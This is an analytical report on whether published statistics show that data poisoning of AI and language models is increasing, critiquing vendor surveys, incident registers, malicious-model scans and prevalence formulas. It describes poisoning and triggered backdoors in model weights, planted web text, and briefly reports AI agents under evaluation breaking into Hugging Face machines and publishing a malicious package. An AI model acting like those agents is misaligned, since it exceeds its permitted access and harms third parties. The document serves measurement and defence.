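IO, formerly ISMS.online, sells software that helps organisations comply with security standards. It surveyed 3,001 cybersecurity and information-security managers in Britain and the United States for its 2025 *State of Information Security Report*. *One in four UK & US firms hit by AI data poisoning* (Mitchell, 2025) reported that 26% of the respondents' organisations had experienced data poisoning in the past year.

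That is about 780 managers. The survey is easily large enough, since chance would move the result of a random sample this size by less than two percentage points either way. But it is hard to know what those managers meant by their answers.

Mitchell describes the attacks as corrupting the training data of AI systems but doesn't give the wording of the question, which would affect what managers counted. A manager who saw only the words "AI data poisoning" might have thought of a false web page that the company's chatbot looked up, or of bad records that nobody planted. If the question asked about attacks in general, some managers may have included a suspicious file that a filter blocked. Others may have been thinking of a supplier's model rather than their own.

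The survey also covered AI systems of every kind, and Mitchell mentions fraud detection as an example. A manager who had caught spammers corrupting a spam filter's training data could correctly report data poisoning, even though no language model was involved. This may reconcile the 26% with Semgrep's statement, ten months later, that there was no public evidence of anyone deliberately poisoning a widely used open model.

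Only 20% of the organisations reported an incident involving deepfakes or cloning, which is also surprising. An employee who gets a video call from a fake chief executive has a fair chance of realising it, at least after sending money, whereas poisoned training data usually leaves nothing for an employee to notice. It would be strange, though not impossible, if more organisations had discovered poisoning than deepfakes or cloning.

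The share of organisations using "AI, machine learning, or blockchain" for security rose from 27% to 79% in a year. A jump that large could mean that IO changed its sample or its questions between the two surveys. Mitchell gives no earlier figure for data poisoning, so the 26% isn't evidence of a rise or a fall.

IO's chief executive, Chris Newton-Smith, responded to the findings by recommending standards such as ISO 42001, which covers AI management. IO's business is helping companies meet such standards.

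### Where the 41% comes from

In July 2026 Informzashchita, a Russian company that sells security testing, published a higher figure. According to CNews' *В ИИ-приложениях почти каждая третья уязвимость является высокорисковой* (2026), 41% of organisations that had experienced AI incidents attributed them to data or model poisoning. The same share blamed unsafe handling of model output, and 44% blamed employees who used unauthorised AI tools.

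The 41% is a share of only those organisations that had an incident, a condition that is easily lost in retelling. A second article based on Informzashchita's material, CNews' *Доверие к полной ИИ-автоматизации пентестов упало до 9%* (2026), gives percentages of incidents instead of organisations.

The share of companies that have experienced poisoning can be much larger than poisoning's share of incidents. If one company has had nine prompt injections and one poisoning, and another has had a single leak, half of the companies have experienced poisoning, but it accounts for only one of the 11 incidents, or 9%.

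The percentages for the 11 listed causes add up to 342%, so respondents must have been able to choose several. On average, each organisation with an incident seems to have picked between three and four. The figures therefore look like answers to a checklist that each respondent filled in once, rather than a classification of individual incidents.

CNews attributes the results to Informzashchita's experts, but they appear to come from Cobalt, a company that sells penetration testing, in which hired testers try to break into a customer's systems. Several details match Cobalt's *2026 AI and Pentesting Pulse Report* (2026) or its other publications:

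- Both surveys had 455 respondents.
- In both, 78% of security teams had seen automated tools miss real flaws.
- Support for fully automated testing fell by 20 percentage points in a year in both.
- Both rate 32% of the flaws found in AI applications as high-risk, compared with 12% of flaws overall.
- Informzashchita gives 19 days as the 2025 repair time for serious flaws, and so does Cobalt's *State of LLM Application Security Report*. Cobalt calls this a mean, whereas Informzashchita calls it a median.

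That many matches can hardly be a coincidence, so the 41% is very probably Cobalt's too, although it isn't in the company's April 2026 press release.

In Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, the one in five is a share of all the organisations surveyed. According to TechIntelPro's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in Last Year* (2026), which reprints Cobalt's press release, a further 18% were unsure and 19% preferred not to answer. That leaves about 43% who said no, so roughly a third of those who gave a definite answer had experienced an incident.

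If the 41% applies to that one in five, about 8% of all the organisations reported poisoning, or around 37 of the 455 respondents. The 41% would then be based on only 91 respondents, with a 95% confidence interval of about 31% to 51%. This calculation assumes that both results come from one survey. *AI flaws & supply-chain risks top new pentesting report* (Lagonsin, 2026) gives the sample for the April report as 450, which could be the same survey with a rounded total.

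The 8% estimate is less than a third of IO's 26%, but both could be right, because the populations differ and IO asked about AI systems in general while Cobalt asked about language models. The 41% and IO's figure are not evidence of a rise, because the 41% is a share of organisations that had already had an incident, while IO's figure is a share of all organisations.

Cobalt's respondents may also have counted accidents as poisoning. Nine of the 11 causes in the survey match headings in OWASP's 2025 list, so the survey probably took its options from there, and OWASP's poisoning entry covered accidents as well as attacks.

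A Russian survey produced a much lower figure for a broader category. AppSec Solutions, which sells protection for AI systems, worked with a trade association to question just over 50 software companies. Only 4%, or about two companies, reported confirmed attacks of any kind on AI. Another 69% had recorded no attacks but had not assessed the threats either, according to CNews' *Три четверти бизнеса, внедряющего искусственный интеллект, не внедряет кибербезопасность* (2026). Yuri Shabalin, AppSec Solutions' director of AI security, said that a report of no incidents was not a measurement in those conditions. The 4% is also a weak measurement, since most of the other companies had no means of finding an attack.

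### A hundred malicious models

JFrog, which sells tools for managing and securing software, scanned models on Hugging Face in early 2024 and found about 100 malicious ones. In *Data poisoning attacks*, Sam Curry, a security executive at Zscaler, treated them as an example of data poisoning and moved directly to the risk that somebody might tamper with the data behind ChatGPT.

JFrog found files that could run an attacker's code on a user's computer. Like the infostealer repository of May 2026, they count as malicious model files, and their number does not measure how common poisoned models are.

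Some of the 100 models may not have been hostile. Some of the code contained internet addresses belonging to a South Korean research network, which suggests that researchers may have uploaded it, perhaps to demonstrate the weakness. If so, those models belong in a count of files that were dangerous to open, but not in a count of criminal attacks.

One scan can't show whether malicious files are increasing. To measure that, someone would have to repeat the scan with the same detection rules and report how many models they checked each time.

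### Round-ups and registers

Lists of individual incidents avoid some of these problems, because a reader can look at each case and decide whether it fits. OWASP publishes one such list, a round-up of attacks connected with AI. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* summarises the edition for the third quarter of 2026 and gives its three most consequential cases:

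- AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face's systems and ran code on 41 machines that process datasets.
- Two waves of self-spreading malware infected software packages and used the configuration files of AI coding assistants to keep running.
- An agent built on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious Python package during an evaluation, and 15 real systems ran it.

None of these is poisoning, although the wording could mislead someone searching the round-up for keywords. The second wave of malware "backdoored" 32 packages from the software company Red Hat, in the older sense of giving intruders a hidden way in. The machines at Hugging Face handled datasets, but the summary mentions no tampering with training data.

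A quarterly series would also put some incidents in the wrong quarter. OWASP's third-quarter edition covers incidents that became public between July and September, including the two waves of malware that struck in May and June. The delay could be far longer for poisoning, since a planted document may take months to reach a finished model and even longer to be discovered.

OWASP's better-known list ranks the ten main risks in language-model applications and does not count incidents. Practitioners put prompt injection first in the August 2026 edition. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, it would not have made the top ten if OWASP had ranked risks by recorded incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that companies work hard to stop such attacks, so fewer successful ones reach a public database. A change in a risk's position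 on the list may therefore reflect practitioners' concerns more than the incidents they have experienced. The magazine gives no incident count for poisoning.

Google's threat-intelligence group has mainly reported on problems other than poisoning. In November 2025 it described malware that prompted Gemini to rewrite the malware's code so that security software wouldn't recognise it. In February 2026 it reported attempts to copy models by sending them large numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. The malware used a model to carry out an attack, and the copying reproduced a model's abilities without altering its weights.

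The press has written most about poisoning as an organised business in China. The March 2026 broadcast that exposed the invented smartwatch also featured a company that sells generative engine optimisation. Its head claimed to have served more than 200 clients in a year, according to 董 (2026), in *大模型被“投毒”之后，AI时代需要寻找责任的“锚点”*. This figure counts customers, and the person who gave it had an interest in sounding successful. One customer may have paid for hundreds of false articles and another for a few, and some may have got nothing for their money. As with the watch, any effect most likely came through web search, so these would mostly be cases of retrieval poisoning.

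China's Ministry of State Security addressed AI poisoning again in April. It described false product reviews that chatbots absorb from the web, and separately warned of people who use fine-tuning or plug-ins to hide triggered instructions in a model's weights. The ministry said a complete illicit industry had grown up around the practice, as 聯合新聞網's *陸國安部警惕「AI投毒」 實施意識形態滲透* reported, but gave no number of cases and named no poisoned model.

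This industry also appears in the incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The monitor draws on news coverage and uses AI to write its summaries. OECD's *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026), dated 20 April, closely resembles the ministry's warning and presents it as exposing people who put false data and backdoors into large models. This one record could represent hundreds of paid campaigns, or none that changed a model's weights. Counting such records by quarter would measure how often journalists covered the subject. The AI Incident Database, another public register, also relies heavily on published reports.

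In the table, "unclear" means that the publisher has not established whether anyone's tampering changed a model.

| Publisher | Unit counted | Population | Period | Figure or change | Poisoning attempts, successes or neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IO | Organisations reporting data poisoning | 3,001 managers in Britain and the US | Year before September 2025 | 26%; no earlier figure | Unclear |
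| Informzashchita, probably from Cobalt | Organisations naming poisoning as a cause of incidents | Only those with incidents, from a survey of 455 people | Published July 2026 | 41%; no earlier figure | Unclear |
| AppSec Solutions | Companies with confirmed attacks on AI | Just over 50 Russian software companies | Published September 2026 | 4%; no earlier figure | Neither; covers all attacks on AI |
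| Cross Technologies and Infera | Attacks on AI, about 20% of them poisoning | Not stated | First quarter of 2025 to first quarter of 2026 | All attacks at least doubled | Attempts, apparently, for the 20% |
| JFrog | Malicious model files | Models on Hugging Face | Early 2024 | About 100, from one scan | Neither |
| Solar | Software flaws in AI services | Flaws reported in public sources | Second to third quarter of 2026 | From 33 to 46 | Neither |
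| Kaspersky | Software flaws in AI services | Not stated | Last quarter of 2025 to second quarter of 2026 | Tenfold, to 935 | Neither |
| Positive Technologies | Intrusion attempts made with AI | Not stated | Second to third quarter of 2026 | About fivefold, to 1.7 million | Neither |
| OWASP round-up | Selected incidents | Incidents made public that quarter | Third quarter of 2026 | Three main cases, none of them poisoning | Neither |
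| OECD monitor | Events in the news | News coverage | April 2026 | One record of an industry in China | Unclear |

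## Whether the figures show that poisoning is rising

Suppose somebody did publish a quarterly count of poisoning incidents in language models, and it went from four to eight. Most readers would conclude that poisoning had doubled. That follows only if four other things are true:

- The people counting used the same definition in both quarters.
- The cases they saw were typical of all cases.
- Nobody had become better at finding poisoning or more willing to report it.
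- The increase was too large to be chance.

If one of these is false, the count doesn't support the conclusion, although poisoning may be rising anyway.

The number of poisoned models can rise while the share that are poisoned stays the same. If a download site has one million models this year, 100 of them poisoned, and two million next year, 200 of them poisoned, the number has doubled, but someone who picks a model at random runs the same risk as before. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, argue that raw counts of AI incidents do not separate how readily people report incidents, how widely they use the systems, and how often that use does harm. People use AI far more than they did two years ago, so a count could rise for that reason alone.

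### Changes in what people count

OWASP seems to have widened its definition of poisoning in August 2026 to include retrieval. Suppose there are 10 cases of training-data poisoning and 30 of retrieval poisoning every quarter. A team that started counting retrieval in August would report a rise from 10 cases a quarter to 40, even though the actual number of cases had not changed.

Even with a fixed definition, reviewers can disagree about individual cases. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) looked at public databases of AI incidents and found three entries that might qualify, depending on the definition. It recommends regular audits because people review the entries by hand and classify them differently.

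The unit of counting matters as much as the definition. Zhang and colleagues searched Common Crawl for pages generated by tarpits, tools that feed junk or false text to AI crawlers. They checked eight addresses that people had disclosed on Reddit and found 564 different documents from three of them. They also found 4,353 documents on two sites run by the developer of another tarpit, Iocaine, but excluded these because no Reddit post in their data had disclosed the sites. The rule was reasonable and openly stated, but including the two sites would have made the total almost nine times as large.

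Most of the 564 documents came from a single Nepenthes maze run by the tool's developer. Common Crawl stored 53 of its pages in four crawls in the first half of 2025, and captured its pages 511 times in six crawls in the first half of 2026. Counting pages would show a nearly tenfold rise, even though the number of mazes did not change.

Mengesha and colleagues found a more extreme example of this when they searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching records for 2024 and 12 for 2025, a sixfold rise. But they estimated that the 2024 records covered two conversations, while the 2025 records covered between 10,014 and 110,025. Three of the 2025 records drew on broad material, such as a statement from OpenAI about its users, and presumably account for nearly all the conversations.

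People who infer a rise have a good answer to the objection that definitions of poisoning have changed. A new definition raises a count once, on a known date, so it can't explain growth that continues for several quarters afterwards. Researchers can also reclassify all the old records under one definition.

*安全なAIモデルを使っても安心できない 攻撃者が狙う「AIの外側」*, an article on the Japanese technology site @IT, reports a manual classification of records in the OECD's incident monitor, which has no category for attacks on AI. About 240 of the roughly 9,900 records for the two years to August 2026 were of attacks on AI, and their number grew over the period. Most of the cases with confirmed damage occurred in the second year.

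This is better evidence of a rise in attacks on AI than most of the vendors' figures, because one person applied one rule throughout. But it is little evidence of a rise in poisoning because, according to the article, the attackers targeted the inputs and permissions of AI systems rather than the insides of the models.

### Whether the recorded cases are typical

Nobody draws a random sample of poisoning incidents. Public registers depend on journalists, who prefer surprising or controversial stories. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) adds that people submit only a very small fraction of reported incidents to the AI Incident Database, and that almost all of these come from English-language media. It concludes that such data usually reflect reporting behaviour more than how often incidents occur.

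Poisoning is especially likely to be missing from a register of this kind. A model's slight bias towards one aircraft manufacturer isn't news until somebody proves it exists, and the best-documented trade in planted text is in China, where most of the coverage is in Chinese.

Surveys don't rely on press coverage, but their results depend on who answers and how they interpret the question. HiddenLayer, the company that reported the infostealer repository, surveys managers every year about breaches of their AI. In 2024 the headline figure was 77% (BetaNews, *77 percent of companies have seen breaches in their AI*, 2024). A year later HiddenLayer reported that 74% of organisations definitely knew of a breach, up from 67% the year before. The share reporting a breach therefore fell by three percentage points or rose by seven, depending on which 2024 figure is used. Unlike the 67%, the 77% may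 have included people who only suspected a breach.

An unrepresentative sample can still show a trend. If newspapers cover one poisoning case in 20 every year, twice as many stories means about twice as many cases. Mengesha and colleagues recommend comparing periods instead of trusting absolute numbers, because a bias that stays the same largely cancels out.

The figures can show whether poisoning is rising only if the share of incidents that gets reported stays the same. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring against harm from AI, describes two ways that share can change. When AI gets more public attention, people report more incidents. As AI becomes routine, individual incidents get less coverage, so a growing share goes unreported. Attention to poisoning has not been steady. The experiments with 250 documents in October 2025 and the Chinese broadcast about the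 invented smartwatch in March 2026 each gave journalists a new reason to look for cases.

### More reports without more attacks

Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts to poison training data in one quarter. Suppose also that 20% of the attempts (200) get into a training run, and 10% of those (20) change a model in the intended way. If investigators detect and report 10% of those 20 successes, the public hears about two.

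In the next quarter the number of attacks stays the same, but better scanners raise the detection rate to 25%. The public now learns of five cases, so reports have risen by 150% although there were no more attacks than before.

In the third quarter the number of attempts doubles to 2,000, but developers have improved their filters and their later training, so both pass rates halve. Of the 2,000 attempts, 200 (10%) get into a training run, the same number as before, and ten of those (5%) succeed.

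| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Share that reach training | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Share of those that succeed | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Successes | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Share of successes detected and reported | 10% | 25% | 25% |
| Reports, on average | 2 | 5 | 2.5 |

Between the first quarter and the third, attempts doubled, successes halved and reports grew by 25%. Someone who saw only the number of reports couldn't infer either of the other trends.

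These numbers are invented, but detection has changed. Microsoft published its scanner in February 2026, Yan and colleagues published CodeScan in March, and Hughes and colleagues released ToxScreen in July. If companies start using these tools, they will find poisoned models they would have missed in 2025.

Better detection alone could explain even a very large increase in reported poisoning, because hardly anyone was scanning for it at first. Investigators can't catch more than 100% of successful attacks, so if they already caught 10%, better detection could multiply the reports by ten at most. A twentyfold increase would therefore indicate a real rise unless the original rate was 5% or lower. A rate that low would be unlikely for many crimes, but it is plausible for poisoning, and at a starting rate of 1%, better detection could account for a hundredfold increase.

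Another answer is to compare the count with something that better detection should also have raised. According to CNews, for example, AI services made up 5% of the network flaws that Solar recorded in the second quarter of 2026 and 7% in the third. AI services had 33 flaws and then 46, which implies a total of about 660 flaws in each quarter. Solar partly blames AI tools for the increase, but if those tools had been finding more flaws in all kinds of software, the total should have grown. The increase therefore seems specific to AI services, though it may only mean that more people were examining them. A count of poisoned models could be compared in the same way with the count of ordinary malware found in the same scans.

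Reporting delays, by contrast, could hide a real rise, because the latest quarters in any count look emptier than they will once later reports arrive. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) found an average reporting delay of 170 days, or nearly two quarters, across 75 incidents involving self-driving cars in the AI Incident Database. Delays are likely to be longer for poisoning.

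### What companies know and what they must report

HiddenLayer (2026) surveyed 250 IT and security leaders about AI breaches. It found that 31% of the organisations did not know whether they had had one in the past 12 months, which the press release incorrectly describes as "over a third". Although 85% supported mandatory disclosure, 53% admitted that they had withheld a breach report for fear of a backlash.

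The size of the survey is uncertain, because the web page for the full report, HiddenLayer's *AI Threat Landscape 2026* (2026), mentions more than 500 security professionals. HiddenLayer also sells AI security, so it benefits when companies worry about what they are missing.

Neither figure is specific to poisoning. Malware in public model and code repositories was the source of breaches that respondents named most often, at 35%. The 53% is a share of organisations, not of breaches, so it doesn't show how many breaches went unreported.

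Still, the answers suggest that public reports leave out many breaches. This affects estimates of how many breaches there are, but doesn't show that they are increasing, though people sometimes take it as support for a rise. If companies withhold the same share of breaches every year, reports will grow at the same rate as breaches. If they become more open, perhaps because 85% of them really do favour disclosure, reports will grow faster than breaches.

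Reporting laws could in principle settle the matter. Mengesha and colleagues summarise what existed as of May 2026:

| Law | Who reports | What they report | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems | Serious incidents | National authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office |
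| California's SB 53 | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches, loss of control | No public disclosure required |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A handful of frontier developers | Much the same | No public disclosure required |

Mengesha and colleagues found no jurisdiction outside the European Union that required AI-specific incident reports or even encouraged voluntary ones. The European reports can lead to investigations, but the law doesn't require any authority to combine or publish them. The researchers also complain that the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would call serious.

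Few poisoning cases would come under any of these duties. A cookery chatbot that writes gibberish after the word "blorvick" does no serious harm. PoisonGPT came from a small company that altered somebody else's model, and the American laws are not aimed at that kind of developer. If an intruder changed the weights of a model at a frontier company, that might well count as a security breach, but it would not have to be made public.

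A new reporting duty also changes the number of reports. If developers send New York more reports in 2027 than they volunteered in 2026, the law will be the obvious explanation, and anyone comparing the two years will have to allow for it.

Companies listed on American stock exchanges also describe their risks in regulatory filings. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared these filings with 1,901 AI incidents. It left out private companies, although OpenAI alone was linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet, according to the study. A match between an incident and a filing meant only that the company had mentioned that type of risk. These filings can't be used to count poisoning cases.

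### How much growth chance can produce

A rise from four reports to eight is growth of 100%. If the underlying rate of reports had not changed, each of the 12 reports would have been equally likely to fall in either quarter, like heads or tails in a coin toss. Of the 4,096 possible sequences of 12 tosses, 794 have at least eight heads, so the probability of a rise at least this large by chance is about 0.19.

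If the underlying rate of reports had not changed, about one in five pairs of quarters with 12 reports in total would still show a jump at least that large. On the same assumption, the probability of a rise at least as large as the one in the earlier example, from two reports to five, is about 0.23. Starting from four reports, the second quarter would need 12 for the probability to fall below 0.05, the usual threshold. The same percentage growth is much stronger evidence when the numbers are larger. If reports rose from 40 to 80, the probability would be about one in 6,000.

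The number of reports probably varies more than coin tosses would, because one campaign can produce several reports. If every campaign led to four reports, a rise from four to eight would mean one campaign in the first quarter and two in the second. If each of those three campaigns was equally likely to fall in either quarter, there would be a 50% chance of at least two falling in the second.

Companies choose which figures to announce, which makes the problem worse. If ten companies each track a separate count, and each count totals 12 reports over two quarters while the underlying rate doesn't change, the chance that at least one company can announce a doubling is about 88%.

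A rise that chance could explain may still be real. If the true rate of reports had doubled, a test on 12 reports would reach the usual threshold for significance only about 18% of the time. With so few reports, the lack of a significant increase is almost no evidence against a rise. Several rises in a row would be more convincing than one large jump.

Chance can't explain the biggest published increase, from about 340,000 intrusion attempts to 1.7 million, but those figures don't count poisoning. HiddenLayer's rise from 67% to 74% is borderline, because the seven-point difference has a margin of error of about eight points if 250 people answered each of the two surveys. No one can test the doubling that Cross Technologies estimated, because CNews doesn't give the number of attacks.

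### Estimating prevalence from scans

Scans offer a way to measure poisoning without waiting for anyone to report it. A researcher runs a detector on a large number of models and works out from the flagged share how many must be poisoned. Let *q* be the flagged share, *d* the detection rate, *f* the false alarm rate and *π* the prevalence, the share that really are poisoned. Flagged models are either poisoned models that the detector caught or clean ones that it flagged by mistake:

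*q* = *dπ* + *f*(1 − *π*)

Solving for *π* gives

*π* = (*q* − *f*) ÷ (*d* − *f*)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits this formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the formula works only if *d* is larger than *f*, meaning that the detector does better than guessing.

If 100 of 100,000 models are poisoned, a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate would flag 90 poisoned models and 999 clean ones, or 1,089 in all. Reporting 1,089 suspicious models would overstate the problem about elevenfold. The formula corrects this by subtracting the false alarm rate from the flagged share, 1.089%, and dividing the result by the detection rate minus the false alarm rate. This gives (0.01089 − 0.01) ÷ (0.9 − 0.01) = 0.001, or 100 models in 100,000.

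The correction depends on knowing the false alarm rate almost perfectly. If the researcher assumes a slightly wrong one, the same 1,089 flags give very different answers:

| Assumed false alarm rate | Estimated number of poisoned models |
|---|---|
| 0.9% | 212 |
| 1.0% (the true rate) | 100 |
| 1.1% | −12 |

The formula gives an impossible negative number of poisoned models because, at 1.1%, the researcher expects more false alarms than there are flags. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the same formula to measure how often reviewers of scientific papers make similar comments, sets negative results to zero. This is sensible, but a reader who sees "zero poisoned models" will think the scan found there were none, when it failed to measure how many there were.

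Measuring a 1% false alarm rate to within a tenth of a percentage point would require testing the detector on about 38,000 models known to be clean. Even that precision would not rule out any value in the table's range. The tests of Microsoft's scanner and CodeScan used fewer than 30 clean models each.

*Counting the Uncounted* (2026) dealt with the same problem in a search of police crash reports for harm to pregnant women. According to the paper, when about one record in a thousand is a true case, the corrected count is meaningless unless the false alarm rate is close to zero. The study therefore applied the correction only to a narrower group of records in which true cases were about a thousand times more common. For models, a comparable group might be uploads from accounts with lookalike names, though the result would describe only those uploads.

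A detector that misses most cases also makes the true rate hard to estimate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an automated judge that caught only about a fifth of the faults in AI agents that handle transactions. The judge flagged nothing in one dataset, and no formula can recover the true rate from zero flags. In the study's illustration, if such a judge flags one case in ten, the true share could be anywhere from 29% to 56%.

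Trends are even easier to get wrong than single estimates. Suppose the number of poisoned models stays at 100, but new model designs raise the detector's false alarm rate from 1% to 1.1%. The detector then flags 1,189 models. A researcher who still assumes a 1% rate will estimate 212 poisoned models and report that prevalence has more than doubled.

Investigating the flagged models is safer than subtracting an estimate of the false alarms. If the scanner proposes a trigger, an investigator can measure the attack success rate with and without it and discard the flags that fail this test. In the example, this would leave 90 confirmed models, and dividing by the 90% detection rate gives 100 again, without relying on the false alarm rate. However, investigators would have to check all 1,089 flagged models, which is a lot of work, and they could still mistake harmless quirks or jailbreaks for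 backdoors.

### How to count poisoning properly

Mengesha and colleagues suggest writing down the question before counting anything, in the form "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?", where S is the subject, O the opportunity for harm, R the event to count and T the period. For poisoned models, the question might be "Among language models on Hugging Face with at least 1,000 downloads, how many per quarter have a planted behaviour that an investigator can reproduce?" If the definition later changes, the team should recount its old samples under the new one.

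#### Random samples, taken repeatedly

The models should be a new random sample each quarter, drawn the same way every time. If one model in 1,000 is poisoned, a team would need to scan about 23,500 models per quarter to have an 80% chance of noticing that the share had doubled, even with a perfect detector. CodeScan averaged about an hour per model, so 100 machines could scan that many in about ten days.

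A simple random sample would consist mostly of models that nobody uses, so it would help to sample popular models more heavily and report results both per model and per download.

Timing matters too, because bad uploads can disappear quickly. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) found four pieces of real malware in published models, and Hugging Face removed one of those models within two days of hearing about it. A scan on the last day of each quarter would miss most cases like that, so the team should copy models as people upload them. (The four were malicious model files, so they wouldn't count as poisoning.)

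Counting cases of poisoning in web data requires a sample like the one Graf and colleagues drew, of about 182,000 crawled pages. However, they used it to measure opportunities for poisoning and did not look for actual poison. Repeating their measurement on every crawl would show whether those opportunities are growing.

But sampling random pages is a poor way to find a small campaign. If a crawl of two billion pages contains 6,300 planted comments, roughly the number needed to get 250 into the training data, a sample of 182,000 pages has a better than even chance of containing none of them. Zhang and colleagues looked up disclosed addresses in the crawl, which is a much better way to find small campaigns. Their method can't measure prevalence, because it finds only what somebody has disclosed, and all three sites with captured pages belonged to the tools' own developers. A good count would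 use both methods and keep their results separate.

#### Planted test cases

The team can check whether detection has changed by planting models it poisoned itself among the ones it scans. Suppose the team confirms 10 poisoned models in one quarter and 15 in the next, but the scanner caught 50 of 100 planted models in the first quarter and 75 of 100 in the second. Dividing by the detection rate gives 20 poisoned models in both quarters, so the increase came entirely from the better scanner.

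Hughes and colleagues have released all of ToxScreen's poisoned models, which would make a convenient starting test set. However, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), which deals with harmful posts on an online platform, warns that error rates from a convenient test set can mislead if its items are easier than the real ones. It recommends estimating them on a subsample drawn in the same way as the main sample. The team could do this for false alarms, but doing it for the detection rate would require a supply of real poisoned models, which nobody has. The team would therefore have to keep inventing new backdoors and keep some of them secret from the scanner's designers.

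Storing old samples gives a second check. When a better scanner comes out, the team can run it on last year's models as well as this year's, so the same tool produces both numbers. Rescanning is fairly easy for web pages because Common Crawl keeps its old crawls, but it is harder for models that a site has deleted.

#### Attempts, successes and denominators

Attempts and successes need to be counted separately. Zhang and colleagues counted planted pages and tested whether filters would remove them, but they trained no models, so their study doesn't show whether any attempt worked. Graf and colleagues trained models with between 65 million and 1.3 billion weights on measured doses of poison that they had written themselves. Their results show what a given dose does, but not how often anyone has administered one.

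For each column, the team should publish how many items it scanned, skipped, flagged, investigated and confirmed. Four poisoned models among 50,000 one year and eight among 200,000 the next would mean that cases had doubled while prevalence had halved. The team should also date each case by when the tampering happened and revise earlier quarters as late reports come in.

Collision rates can be calculated for self-driving cars tested in California because the state requires every company that tests them on public roads to report its collisions, and also has records of miles driven. Abraham and colleagues used this data as a benchmark for the AI Incident Database, which is based on press reports. They tried to correct the database's counts for delay, media attention and distance driven, and concluded that the corrections were inadequate without a panel of experts to interpret them. Poisoning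 has no equivalent of the collision reports, and the nearest equivalent of miles driven, the number of models in use and how often people use them, is mostly private.
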